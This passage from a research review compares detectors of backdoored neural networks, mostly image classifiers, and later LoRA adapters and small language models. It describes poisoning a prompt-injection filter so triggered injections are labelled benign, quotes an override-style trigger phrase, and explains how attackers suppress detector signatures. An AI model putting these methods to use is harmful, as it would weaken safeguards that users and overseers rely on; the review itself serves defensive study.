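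An attacker can exploit this dependence on the last layer. When Yu and colleagues froze a clean network's last layer and planted the backdoor in the earlier ones, DFBScanner's detection rate fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The attack success rate also dropped by 8 to 9 percentage points. The success rate did not drop in the similar attack on HTell, so an attacker can probably avoid this drop.

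Six researchers worked on both papers, and the two benchmarks share most of their attacks and architectures, so the results do not independently confirm each other.

### Gradients, images or calibration networks

Each gain in speed or accuracy over MM-BD comes with an extra requirement.

| Method | What it examines | Gradients | Clean images | Networks of known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | Whole network | Yes | None | None |
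| MM-BD with CSO | Whole network | Yes | About 10 per class | None |
| Rayan contest detector | Network after an early block | Yes | 1% of the training data | Some, to choose the settings |
| HTell | Head | No | None | 85 clean, 485 backdoored |
| DFBScanner | Last layer's weights and biases | No | None | 160 clean, 864 backdoored |

MM-BD suits a user with a single downloaded network and nothing to compare it with. If the user can collect ten images per class, CSO is better because it finds more backdoors and raises fewer false alarms. The MM-BD figures above come from its developers, and it did much worse in some other groups' tests.

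HTell and DFBScanner suit a platform that has to check thousands of networks, because HTell takes about 13 milliseconds per network and DFBScanner about one. These times leave out calibration. HTell's 570 calibration networks cover 20 combinations of architecture and dataset, or about 28 per combination. Training that many takes roughly 17 hours of computing, at the 35 minutes per run that Wang and colleagues report. MM-BD could test about 2,200 CIFAR-10 networks in that time, so it is faster overall for checking a few networks of an unfamiliar kind.

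A platform can avoid calibrating a threshold or building a profile of clean networks by comparing the networks it hosts with one another. Yu and colleagues tested this with DFBScanner by mixing three backdoored networks into each group of clean ones with the same architecture and dataset. By flagging the networks whose scores differed most from the others', DFBScanner identified 51 of the 54 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This only works if most of the networks in a group are clean.

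## How reliable the signatures are across attacks and clean models

MM-BD found 77–100% of the CIFAR-10 backdoors its developers planted. Other groups have since run it and several other detectors on their own networks, with very different results. Most of these groups were proposing a rival method and had little reason to make the older ones perform well. Their tests still help to show whether a detector works on networks its developers did not train.

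### When a signature reverses

Su and colleagues compared Model X-ray with three earlier detectors. One of them, MNTD, trains a classifier on 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored stand-in networks. These are the average AUROCs over seven all-to-one attacks:

| Data | Architecture | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 0.768 | 0.603 | 0.863 |
| German traffic signs | MobileNet-V3 | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.743 |
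| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-34 | 0.874 | 0.582 | 0.703 |
| ImageNet-10 | Vision transformer | 0.872 | 0.527 | 0.207 |

MNTD did little better than guessing, although preparing it took 12 to 20 hours per dataset. Su and colleagues think that what it learned from the backdoors in the stand-in models did not carry over to the real backdoors. Neural Cleanse (2019) was the most consistent of the three methods. MM-BD was the best on CIFAR-10 and by far the worst on the vision transformers.

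An AUROC of 0.207 means that a backdoored transformer looked more suspicious than a clean one in only about 21% of pairs, whereas a detector with no information would score about 0.5. The signature was reversed, since clean transformers usually had the more unusual margins. Inverting the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.793 on these networks but cut it from 0.863 to 0.137 on CIFAR-10. A defender would have to know in advance which direction applies to a given architecture.

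Reversals also appeared on CIFAR-10 when Su and colleagues changed which classes a patch backdoor redirected. They trained ten networks for each mapping:

| Source classes | Target classes | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.845 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.826 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.423 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.284 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.439 | 0.671 |

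MM-BD's detection results went from perfect to almost entirely wrong as the number of source classes fell from ten to two. Neural Cleanse still worked with fewer source classes but dropped below chance once there were three target classes, probably because several classes then had small masks and none stood out.

Su and colleagues do not explain the reversals. One possible cause is masking. Suppose a clean network has a maximum margin of 20 for ship, which looks unusual because every other class has a margin of about 10. A weak backdoor then raises deer from 10 to 18. Ship still has the largest margin, but MM-BD now compares it with a group that includes 18, so it stands out less and the backdoored network looks more normal than the clean one. A strong backdoor that raised deer to 40 would still stand out.

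Masking may not be the full explanation, because other groups found no such reversal. The MM-BD paper reports detecting 85% of CIFAR-10 backdoors with a single source class, and Yang and colleagues detected 66% of one-to-one patch backdoors with the same method. The networks or the implementations probably differed in some way that nobody has identified.

### Seven older detectors on one benchmark

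Yu and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using the benchmark they built for HTell. They tested HTell on all 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks. The older methods were too slow for that (Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for one vision transformer), so the researchers tested them on a subset of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks.

| Detector | What it examines | Backdoors detected | Clean networks flagged |
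|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Small triggers in the image | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| FeatureRE | Triggers in the internal features | 44.0% | 11.6% |
| DF-TND | Adversarial perturbations | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| DQ | Average weights in the last layer | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| FreeEagle | Optimised features in the later layers | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| MM-BD | Maximum margins | 35.1% | 19.4% |
| BARBIE | Optimised features in the later layers | 87.9% | 59.1% |
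| HTell | Response of the head to random features | 99.0% | 1.7% |

The total detection rate for Neural Cleanse must be a mistake, because it is lower than the method's rate on each of the four datasets. Weighting those four rates by the number of networks gives about 56%. BARBIE's task was easier than that of the other methods because it only had to flag a network as backdoored, without identifying the target class.

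Badly chosen thresholds are unlikely to explain these results, because Yu and colleagues retuned each older detector for every combination of dataset and architecture, using networks they knew to be clean or backdoored. MM-BD's developers had rejected such tuning as unrealistic, but even with it, the method flagged about a fifth of the clean networks.

The network's architecture made a large difference to detection, even for simple patches. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues planted the same eight patches in five architectures. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD found 88% of the backdoors in EfficientNets, 25% in ResNet-18s and 6% in GoogLeNets. It also flagged half of the clean GoogLeNets. DQ found every backdoor in the GoogLeNets and none in the PreActResNet-18s. In another test, MM-BD flagged 3 of 20 clean ResNet-18s but 19 of 20 clean ResNet-50s. A detector that does well on average across architectures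 can therefore be useless on the one a defender has.

MM-BD's developers argue that large margins come from repeated training on the same trigger. If so, there is no reason to expect them from DFBA, an attack that writes a backdoor directly into a network's weights in about ten milliseconds, without any training. MM-BD found only 2 of the 64 DFBA backdoors. HTell found all 64 with no false positives, so the attack still enlarged the target class's region in the head.

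### A result that depends on who runs the test

In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results with MM-BD on ResNet-18s trained on TinyImageNet, detecting 92.5–95% of backdoors and flagging at most 5% of clean networks. On the same dataset, Yu and colleagues had detected 20% of backdoors and flagged 16% of clean networks. Yu and colleagues used more kinds of attack and four architectures, none of them an ordinary ResNet-18. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but either one alone would give the wrong impression of the method.

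The Lie Detector method compares two networks that different providers trained for the same task. It searches for a trigger that makes their internal features disagree, and checks whether further training on clean data weakens the trigger's effect. To show that the method works beyond ordinary classifiers, the researchers also adapted MM-BD and another detector, TED, to models that combine images and text. On CLIP, which matches images with captions, MM-BD's false positive rate was between 10% and 30%. On LLaVA, which answers questions about images, MM-BD's false positive rate was 45–50% and its detection rate was at most 15%. TED's false positive rate on LLaVA was 50–55%, although the paper's text gives 50% as the highest value.

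At those rates, MM-BD flagged clean LLaVA models at least three times as often as it detected backdoored ones. However, LLaVA generates text and has no fixed list of classes with margins to compare. The result shows that this adaptation of MM-BD failed, but it is weak evidence about whether backdoors leave large margins in classifiers.

### From small datasets to realistic ones

Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences against five attacks on three datasets, in more than 3,000 experiments. Some of the researchers had worked on BAN, one of the defences tested, but they weren't promoting a new method. Most of the 15 defences remove backdoors or protect the training process, so the study is more useful for judging defences in general than detection.

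The defences transferred poorly between datasets. On handwritten digits, the two best kept accuracy between 92% and 99% and held the attack success rate to 10–18%. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Metasift, which the defender applies before training, worked. The others left the backdoor active, reduced accuracy to almost nothing, or did not finish. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings. They acknowledge that this probably understates what some defences could achieve, but a defender facing an unknown attack has no obvious way to choose better settings.

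The study included scaled prediction consistency, which brightens an image and checks whether its label changes. On CIFAR-10, the test's developers reported AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.97 for six attacks. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that, averaged over several attacks and architectures, 49% of triggered images were still classified as the target class after filtering at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 84% were at a rate of 20%. These percentages are not directly comparable with AUROCs, but a filter that lets most triggered images through gives little protection.

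They also ran three whole-model detectors on ten backdoored networks for each setting: Neural Cleanse, BAN and Unicorn, which also tries to reconstruct the trigger. The detectors caught successful patch backdoors but missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, the clean-label attack that CSO found 56% of the time. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other architectures. The test included only backdoored networks, so it could not measure false positives.

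Most of the 183 papers in the review do not discuss what happens when a defender applies the method to a clean model. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. An attacker who knows what a detector measures can often weaken that signature, but only about 58% of the defences were tested against such an attacker.

### Natural features that act like triggers

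Some false alarms come from real shortcuts in clean networks. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pasted a patch of 25×25 pixels into the corner of hummingbird pictures, and a clean ImageNet classifier labelled 78% of them as juncos, another small bird. The network had learned what juncos look like, and the patch contained what looked like a junco's eyes and beak.

Liu and colleagues call such a patch a natural trigger. They found many in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams have to pick out the backdoored networks in a large collection. Many of the networks classify artificial traffic signs, and two classes may both be blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol at the centre. Pasting one symbol over the other changes the class, just as a planted trigger would. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural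 triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

A stricter size limit doesn't solve this problem for a scanner that searches for small triggers. The planted polygons in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let a scanner called ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. A lower limit reduced the false alarms but missed the larger triggers.

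They also expect the problem to affect detectors that perturb the input without searching for a trigger. If two clean classes are very similar, a small perturbation can move an image from one to the other, which makes the network look as sensitive as a backdoored one.

Their solution is to check whether a trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that turns frogs into deer. Let g(x) be the features of image x at a late layer. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M that satisfies two conditions:

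(1 − M) ⊙ g(frog) + M ⊙ g(deer) gives "deer"

(1 − M) ⊙ g(deer) + M ⊙ g(frog) gives "frog"

In words, exchanging the features in M also exchanges the labels. The method finds one mask, M₁, for ordinary frogs and deer, and another, M₂, for frogs with and without the patch. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > q × the smaller of the two masks' sums

where q is a threshold. If M₁ contains ten features, M₂ contains eight, and they share seven, the overlap is 7/8. With q = 0.8, the patch counts as natural. If they share only one feature, the patch works through something other than the normal difference between frogs and deer, which suggests that somebody planted it.

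The next table gives results for polygon triggers in three rounds of the competition, first for ABS alone and then for ABS with EX-RAY checking its alarms.

| Round | Backdoored networks found by ABS | Found with EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged by ABS | Flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

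EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms but also dismissed some real backdoors, including 56 of the 254 that ABS had found in round 2. ABS raised the most false alarms in round 4, where teams received only two to five clean images, down from 10–20 in earlier rounds. With so few images, it is easy to find a pattern that happens to change all their labels.

The same check could wrongly clear a planted trigger that resembles the target class, such as the triggers Yang and colleagues built from pieces of a dog's face with "dog" as the target. Overlap with natural features is therefore evidence about how a trigger works, but it does not prove that the trigger wasn't planted.

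### Class sizes and training recipes

Clean networks can also look suspicious without any small trigger. MM-BD flagged clean networks whose training data contained far more images of trucks than of any other class. This is difficult to correct for when the user of a downloaded network doesn't know how many images of each class it was trained on.

Changes in how clean networks are trained can also cause false alarms, and even a different random seed may be enough. Yu and colleagues suggest that BARBIE flagged 59% of the clean networks in their benchmark because they had trained many of them from scratch with different seeds. A detector calibrated on a narrower set of clean networks would wrongly flag that variation as a sign of a backdoor. The detector of backdoored language models had the same weakness when it raised false alarms after a change of learning rate.

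Testing whether class size explains a large margin requires clean networks trained on classes of unequal size. Measuring the effect of the training recipe requires clean networks trained on the same data with different learning rates, numbers of epochs and augmentation. Most comparisons include neither kind of network, so their false positive rates apply only to clean networks much like the ones tested.

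### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

The false positive rate matters so much because most downloaded networks are presumably clean. Let π be the share of networks with a backdoor, T the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The probability that a flagged network really has a backdoor is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

With π = 1%, T = 90% and F = 5%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 downloaded networks, only about 15% of alarms are correct. A network that passes has about a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1% before the test.

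The same calculation is simpler with odds. Before the test, the odds that a network has a backdoor are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies these odds by T/F, which is 18 here, giving odds of 18 to 99. The higher T/F is, the stronger the evidence an alarm provides. The next table applies this calculation to published results, still assuming that 1% of networks have a backdoor.

| Detector | T | F | T/F | Share of alarms that are correct |
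|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| MM-BD, in Yu and colleagues' test | 35.1% | 19.4% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| ABS, TrojAI round 2 | 92.0% | 39.5% | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| ABS with EX-RAY, TrojAI round 2 | 71.7% | 3.4% | 21 | 17% |
| HTell, full benchmark | 99.0% | 2.1% | 47 | 32% |

The tests used different networks, so the table does not rank the methods. EX-RAY finds fewer backdoors than ABS alone, but a defender might accept that because an EX-RAY alarm is about seven times as strong a sign of a backdoor. Even with HTell, two out of three alarms would be false.

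A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Two independent detectors, each with T/F = 18, would together multiply the odds by 324, so a network that both flagged would have a 77% probability of having a backdoor. But independence is a strong assumption. For example, a natural trigger could fool both Neural Cleanse and ABS, since both search for small patches.

### Setting the threshold

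For half of its alarms to be correct at T = 90%, a detector would need a false positive rate of at most 0.9%. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would require testing about 330 clean networks without a false alarm. Su and colleagues used 20 clean networks for each combination of data and architecture, which is enough to compare the average scores of clean and backdoored networks but far too few to set a threshold for a large collection.

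The rule for choosing a threshold can also favour false alarms. Su and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the detection rate. This score depends on how many of the tuning networks have a backdoor. Each of their main test sets contained 140 backdoored and 20 clean networks. On such a set, flagging everything would give a precision of 87.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.93, although it would be useless as a detector. Yu and colleagues used a safer rule for HTell, maximising detection while keeping the false positive rate below 5% on the calibration networks. The rate on new networks was 2.11%, so the threshold transferred well to networks with the same architectures and datasets.

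A defender can avoid a fixed threshold by ranking networks and examining the most suspicious first, but must still decide how many to examine. Yu and colleagues tested ranking on collections with 10 to 100 backdoored networks for every 100 clean ones. They measured average precision, which is 100% when every backdoored network ranks above every clean one. HTell's average precision was between 91% and 100% on CIFAR-10, depending on the architecture, and above 99% on traffic signs.

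### Backdoor distance

The signatures weaken fairly consistently when less of the data is poisoned, when there are fewer source classes, and when the network's internal representations of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers one measure that covers all three conditions.

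They treat a task as a probability distribution over labelled images. The primary task is the one the user wants, such as photographs with their correct labels. The backdoor task also contains triggered images with the attacker's label. The distance between the two is

d = largest value of [average of h(x, y) on one task − average of h(x, y) on the other]

where h can be any rule that gives each labelled image (x, y) a number between 0 and 1. One can think of h as an ideal inspector who sees a labelled image and guesses which task it came from. If d = 0, no inspector can do better than chance. If d = 1, a perfect inspector is never wrong.

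The distance has a simple form when triggered images never occur naturally. Let B be the images on which the trigger should work, Pr(B) their share of ordinary images, and β the weight that the attacker gives to triggered copies of them. The inspector's best strategy is to look for triggered images, and the formula becomes

d = β · Pr(B) / (1 + β · Pr(B))

The distance d is the share of triggered images in the backdoor task. For an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, Pr(B) is 0.9, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. With β = 0.1, d is 0.083. For a one-to-one attack with the same β, Pr(B) is 0.1 and d falls to 0.0099. Cutting β to 0.01 in the all-to-one attack gives a d of 0.0089, so narrowing an attack to one source class brings the two tasks closer by about as much as using a tenth of the poisoned data.

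To compare kinds of trigger, Tang and colleagues divide d by both Pr(B) and β. The result is close to 1 when triggered images are as easy to distinguish as they can be, and lower when they resemble ordinary images or the network responds to them as a clean one would. They measured it for five existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each with one source class:

| Attack | Normalised distance, β = 0.1 | Attack success rate | Normalised distance, β = 0.005 | Attack success rate |
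|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.98 | 99.97% | 0.95 | 38.85% |
| Clean-label, sinusoidal pattern | 0.99 | 98.10% | 0.94 | 9.88% |
| Matched internal features | 0.67 | 83.38% | 0.18 | 7.69% |
| Mixture of two ordinary images | 1.00 | 86.69% | 1.00 | 45.92% |
| Sample-specific | 1.00 | 98.09% | 1.00 | 20.13% |

Four of the five attacks have a distance close to the maximum, although several were meant to be stealthy. A pattern can be hard for a person to see and still be very unlikely in a natural photograph. The fifth attack trains the network to give triggered and clean images similar internal features, which reduces the distance but also makes the trigger harder to learn.

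Tang and colleagues report, from theory and from experiments with six detectors on four datasets, that backdoors tend to be easier to detect when the distance is larger. This agrees with the lower detection rates for one-to-one attacks and at low poisoning rates. But the distance describes what an ideal inspector of the two tasks could find, while a real detector has only the network and looks for one kind of sign. By this measure, mixtures of two images are as easy to distinguish as any trigger in the table, yet Liu and colleagues note that neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse can detect them, because the trigger is as large as an ordinary object. The distances are also approximate, because Tang and colleagues had to use a generative network to estimate how likely each image is to occur naturally.

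### Semantic backdoors

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural kind of image that the network should never assign to the target class, so the attacker does not need to add a pattern. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, planted such backdoors by adding a group of unrelated pictures to one class. For one CIFAR-10 network, they labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". The network then classified fruit as horses and worked normally on its ten proper classes.

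The added group's roughly 2,500 training images come from CIFAR-100 and make up nearly 5% of the enlarged training set. If fruit never appears in the primary task, Tang and colleagues' distance is also nearly 5%, which is not especially small. Detection is difficult because most detectors look for a small change that works on many images, and no such change needs to exist here. The attacker replaces the whole picture instead of adding a patch that makes the model classify a frog as a horse.

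Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that wants to check a company that trains networks for customers. Posing as a customer, the authority sends the company a dataset and a training recipe. It then trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks with the same data and recipe, and compares the company's network with them. The authority is testing the company and has no use for the network itself, so this setup avoids the objection that anyone with a clean reference network could just use that one.

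The comparison works as follows:

1. Run the suspect network and a clean reference network on the same set of images, such as the test set.
2. For each image, compute 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two networks' lists of logits.
3. Take the standard deviation of these values over all images as the distance between the two networks.
4. Repeat for every clean reference network. The suspect's score is the median distance.
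5. Report a backdoor if the score exceeds a threshold that separates the authority's own clean and backdoored networks well.

The researchers measure performance with Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. In tests with 28 networks, a value above roughly 0.3 is statistically significant. These are the results for ordinary training, with a dash where the paper gives none:

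| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference networks, on test images | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Scaled prediction consistency, best version | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| K-Arm, which searches for small triggers | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| EX-RAY, best version | – | 0.21 |
| SODA, which looks for an outlying class | 0.07 | – |
| DF-TND | 0.00 | – |

The older detectors were at a disadvantage because most of them had no reference networks. For scaled prediction consistency, however, the researchers picked the threshold and the way of combining scores that worked best on each set of networks, which helped it. The zero for DF-TND is partly due to its standard threshold of 100. Its highest score was 14.22, so it declared every network clean. A lower threshold might have detected some backdoored networks.

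The comparison became more accurate when the authority asked for adversarial training. With a small perturbation limit, J for test images rose to 1.00 on both datasets. However, with no false alarms among 14 clean networks, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 19%. The method was less successful on a face recognition task with 100 people, where J was 0.50 for test images and 0.71 at best.

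Berta and colleagues found that the poisoned class also attracted unrelated images that the attacker had not used. In many of the backdoored networks, it became almost a general category for images outside the ten proper classes. Similarly, noisy images drifted towards the target class in Erichson and colleagues' experiments. But some classes in clean networks also attracted far more unrelated images than others, so the defender again needs to know what is normal for a clean network.

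The authority can also generate test images from the suspect network. Berta and colleagues search for images that the network confidently assigns to a class although their internal features differ from those of the class's real images. For the network with the fruit backdoor, some of the generated "horses" looked like fruit. An investigator could use such images to learn what the backdoor responds to, which a distance measurement alone can't reveal. With ordinary training, the generated images gave no better results than the test set on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, and they were almost useless on the face recognition task (J = 0.07). They did better than the test set on dog breeds, with a J of 0.57 compared with 0.43, and gave the best result, 0.72, on a more varied collection of Imagenette networks.

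Training the method's reference networks takes about 100 times as much computing as training one network, though the authority can reuse them as long as the task stays secret. The method can't test a network that a company trained on private data. It may also wrongly report a backdoor when a company has trained for fewer epochs than agreed to save money, although the customer would still have a legitimate complaint.

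### Limits in principle

A better detector might overcome some of these failures, but there are theoretical limits on what any detector can do. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues (2024) study which classes of functions can be defended in a formal version of the problem, where the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

If computing power is unlimited, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. Learning is enough for defending because a defender who can learn the task from clean examples can train a separate model and check whether the suspect model gives the same answer on a given input. The authority in Berta and colleagues' work similarly trains its own reference networks.

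With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can sometimes catch a backdoor without being able to learn the task. But defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can efficiently work out how it works. An attacker can use obfuscation to hide the backdoor from any inspection that finishes in a reasonable time.

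This result implies that no efficient detector can succeed on every network if the networks can represent obfuscated functions. The backdoors in current benchmarks may still be detectable, because ordinary training on poisoned images is not designed to obfuscate the network, and HTell's results show that it can leave obvious traces. A defence that succeeds in this setting does not cover every real attack, because a randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to resemble a natural feature such as a junco's beak, while a real attacker can choose one that does.

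## Whether the signatures appear in language, speech and image-generation models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose inputs can be changed by tiny amounts and whose outputs come from a fixed list of classes. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, and most language models have no list of classes, so a defender has to define an equivalent of each signature before looking for it in these models.

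### What replaces noise, boundaries and target classes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. No token lies halfway between "frog" and "ship", so a defender can't add weak noise to a prompt as they can to a photograph. They can insert or replace tokens, but one replacement may change the meaning completely. The model also outputs a sequence of tokens, computing a logit for every possible next token, but attackers usually want a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, that the model could express in many ways.

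| Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Random noise on the pixels | Unrelated phrases added to the prompt |
| Decision boundary | The point at which changing tokens changes the behaviour |
| Shortcut into the target class | A phrase that changes the behaviour on many prompts |
| Target class | A target behaviour, which may have no fixed wording |

The lack of a target class is the hardest problem to solve. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD run one search per class and look for an outlier among the results. Without classes, they would have to search over every behaviour an attacker might want, and nobody can list them all.

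### A backdoor that spreads to similar phrases

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with two classes. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on set of weights that fits a large language model to one task. The user leaves each large weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new weights = W + BA

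The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the change can be. People share adapters on public websites, so a stranger's adapter carries the same supply-chain risk as a stranger's network.

Lelle's adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a filter that labels prompts "injection" or "benign". A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. To poison the training set, Lelle copied some of its injections, put the trigger in front of each copy, labelled the copies "benign" and added them to the 546 original examples. With 25 such copies, the filter labelled every triggered injection in the test set "benign". Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning.

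To look for the backdoor, Lelle put each of 21 prefixes in front of the test injections and measured how often the adapter labelled them benign. The prefixes were the trigger, five other RFC references, five references to other technical authorities, five phrases of rare words, and five claims of authority. The gap in the last column is the highest rate minus the average.

| Poisoned examples | Highest rate | Average rate | Gap |
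|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Five poisoned examples did not produce a working backdoor, so the low score in that row is correct. Lelle calls the backdoors trained on 15 and 20 examples narrow, because few prefixes activate them, and calls those trained on 25 and 50 generalised. Tests with a larger set of 42 prefixes showed that the adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples had learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. Other RFC references activated the backdoor 96% of the time with a section number and 90% of the time without one. References to other authorities activated it only 17% of the time, even with a section number.

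Narrow and generalised backdoors differ in degree. Lelle describes a narrow backdoor as one unusually effective prefix among others near zero, but at 20 poisoned examples the three best prefixes averaged 0.45. The average rate separates the two kinds, but the gap doesn't, since it is largest for generalised backdoors.

This spreading resembles what happens in image classifiers, where Neural Cleanse finds working patterns that differ from the attacker's trigger, but here the related triggers share a token instead of lying a short distance apart. Which token matters depends on the model. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same data, the model learned to respond to "per" instead of "RFC". In the two adapters where the backdoor worked well, prefixes beginning with "per" succeeded 84–90% of the time and other prefixes 6–10%. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as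 a meaningless control, succeeded at least 85% of the time, because the tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with "per".

A defender therefore has to guess a phrase near the trigger. Lelle tested 30 backdoored adapters with 15–24 poisoned examples each, setting the threshold at the highest score among four clean adapters. Both the gap and the average caught all 30, even when the exact trigger was not among the prefixes. When no prefix contained an RFC reference, the gap caught 25 and the average caught 26, and every backdoor they missed had fewer than 20 poisoned examples. The threshold rule guarantees zero false alarms on those four clean adapters, so the test gives little information about the false positive rate on others. The test also used a trigger whose effect spreads to other prefixes. When Lelle used "system override authorized by admin token A7X" instead, the effect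 did not spread to any other category of prefix, and the gap failed when the exact phrase was not among the prefixes.

Two results fit the earlier evidence that spare capacity helps a network learn a trigger. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time in adapters of rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. With five poisoned examples, it succeeded 26% of the time on average in Qwen 2.5 7B and never in the 1.5B model. In a small test, the threshold from the 1.5B model flagged all six backdoored 7B adapters and did not flag the one clean adapter.

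A test of the adapter's weights transferred less well. Lelle measured the size of the adapter's update, BA, to each of the 196 weight matrices and computed the standard deviation of these sizes. This statistic had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 1.5B model but 0.65 on the 7B model, where changing the random seed affected it more than poisoning did. The threshold for rank-16 adapters also flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32 and missed all three backdoored adapters of rank 8.

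### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* goes further and tries to recover part of the trigger phrase from the weights. Its backdoors have no target class. The models answer questions about capital cities, and when a prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

The method computes how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token k in the vocabulary:

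salience(k) = average length of ΔW · x(k)

Here ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. The vector x(k) is what enters that matrix when the model reads token k, and the defender obtains it by running the original base model. Salience alone is a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the saliences had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its usual value in clean models:

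z(k) = (salience(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The method repeats this for several early layers and reports the token with the highest z. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, and for all six in a third family that had learned the task poorly.

The highest z can also serve as an alarm, with the threshold at the largest value among clean models held out for this purpose. The margins by which backdoored models exceeded it differed between families:

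| Model | Score of backdoored models, relative to the threshold |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.2–12.3 times |
| GPT-2-medium | 1.96–6.95 times |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.34–4.52 times |

The Qwen threshold comes from a single clean model, so its margin, already the smallest, is also the least certain. The false alarms at a quarter of the usual learning rate were two of the six clean models in one test. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. Rescaling corrects for one difference in training, but zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%.

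The statistic measures something similar to the high weights that Cinà and colleagues found under the patch in a linear classifier. Both show unusual sensitivity to the trigger, and neither depends on a bias towards a target class. However, the trace in the language models is not the mechanism of the backdoor, because the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after the researcher restored all the examined weights to their original values. In one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor, the method still ranked a trigger token first. By contrast, the titration score in Erichson and colleagues' experiments rose only when the backdoor worked.

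An attacker who knows the statistic can also suppress it by adding it as a penalty to the training loss. With this penalty, the attack success rate remained at 100%, and the method failed to identify the trigger in all eight models.

### Speech: stable under mixing, fragile under distortion

Sound is easier to test than text because a recording can be altered by small amounts and many speech models choose from a fixed list of speakers or commands. *STEP* relies on both facts to check individual recordings, and it needs access only to the model's predicted labels.

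The detector alters each recording in two ways. It mixes in other people's speech at three strengths, five times each, which tends to change the model's label for a clean recording. It also applies 11 distortions, such as noise, room echo and changes of speed, which tend to leave that label unchanged because the speaker should still be recognisable. If the recording contains a trigger, the label may stay the same under mixing because the trigger dominates the prediction, or change under distortion because the distortion breaks the trigger.

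For each kind of disturbance, an outlier detector learns the normal pattern of label changes from clean recordings. STEP combines the two detectors' scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean recordings. The test takes 26 queries in addition to the original prediction.

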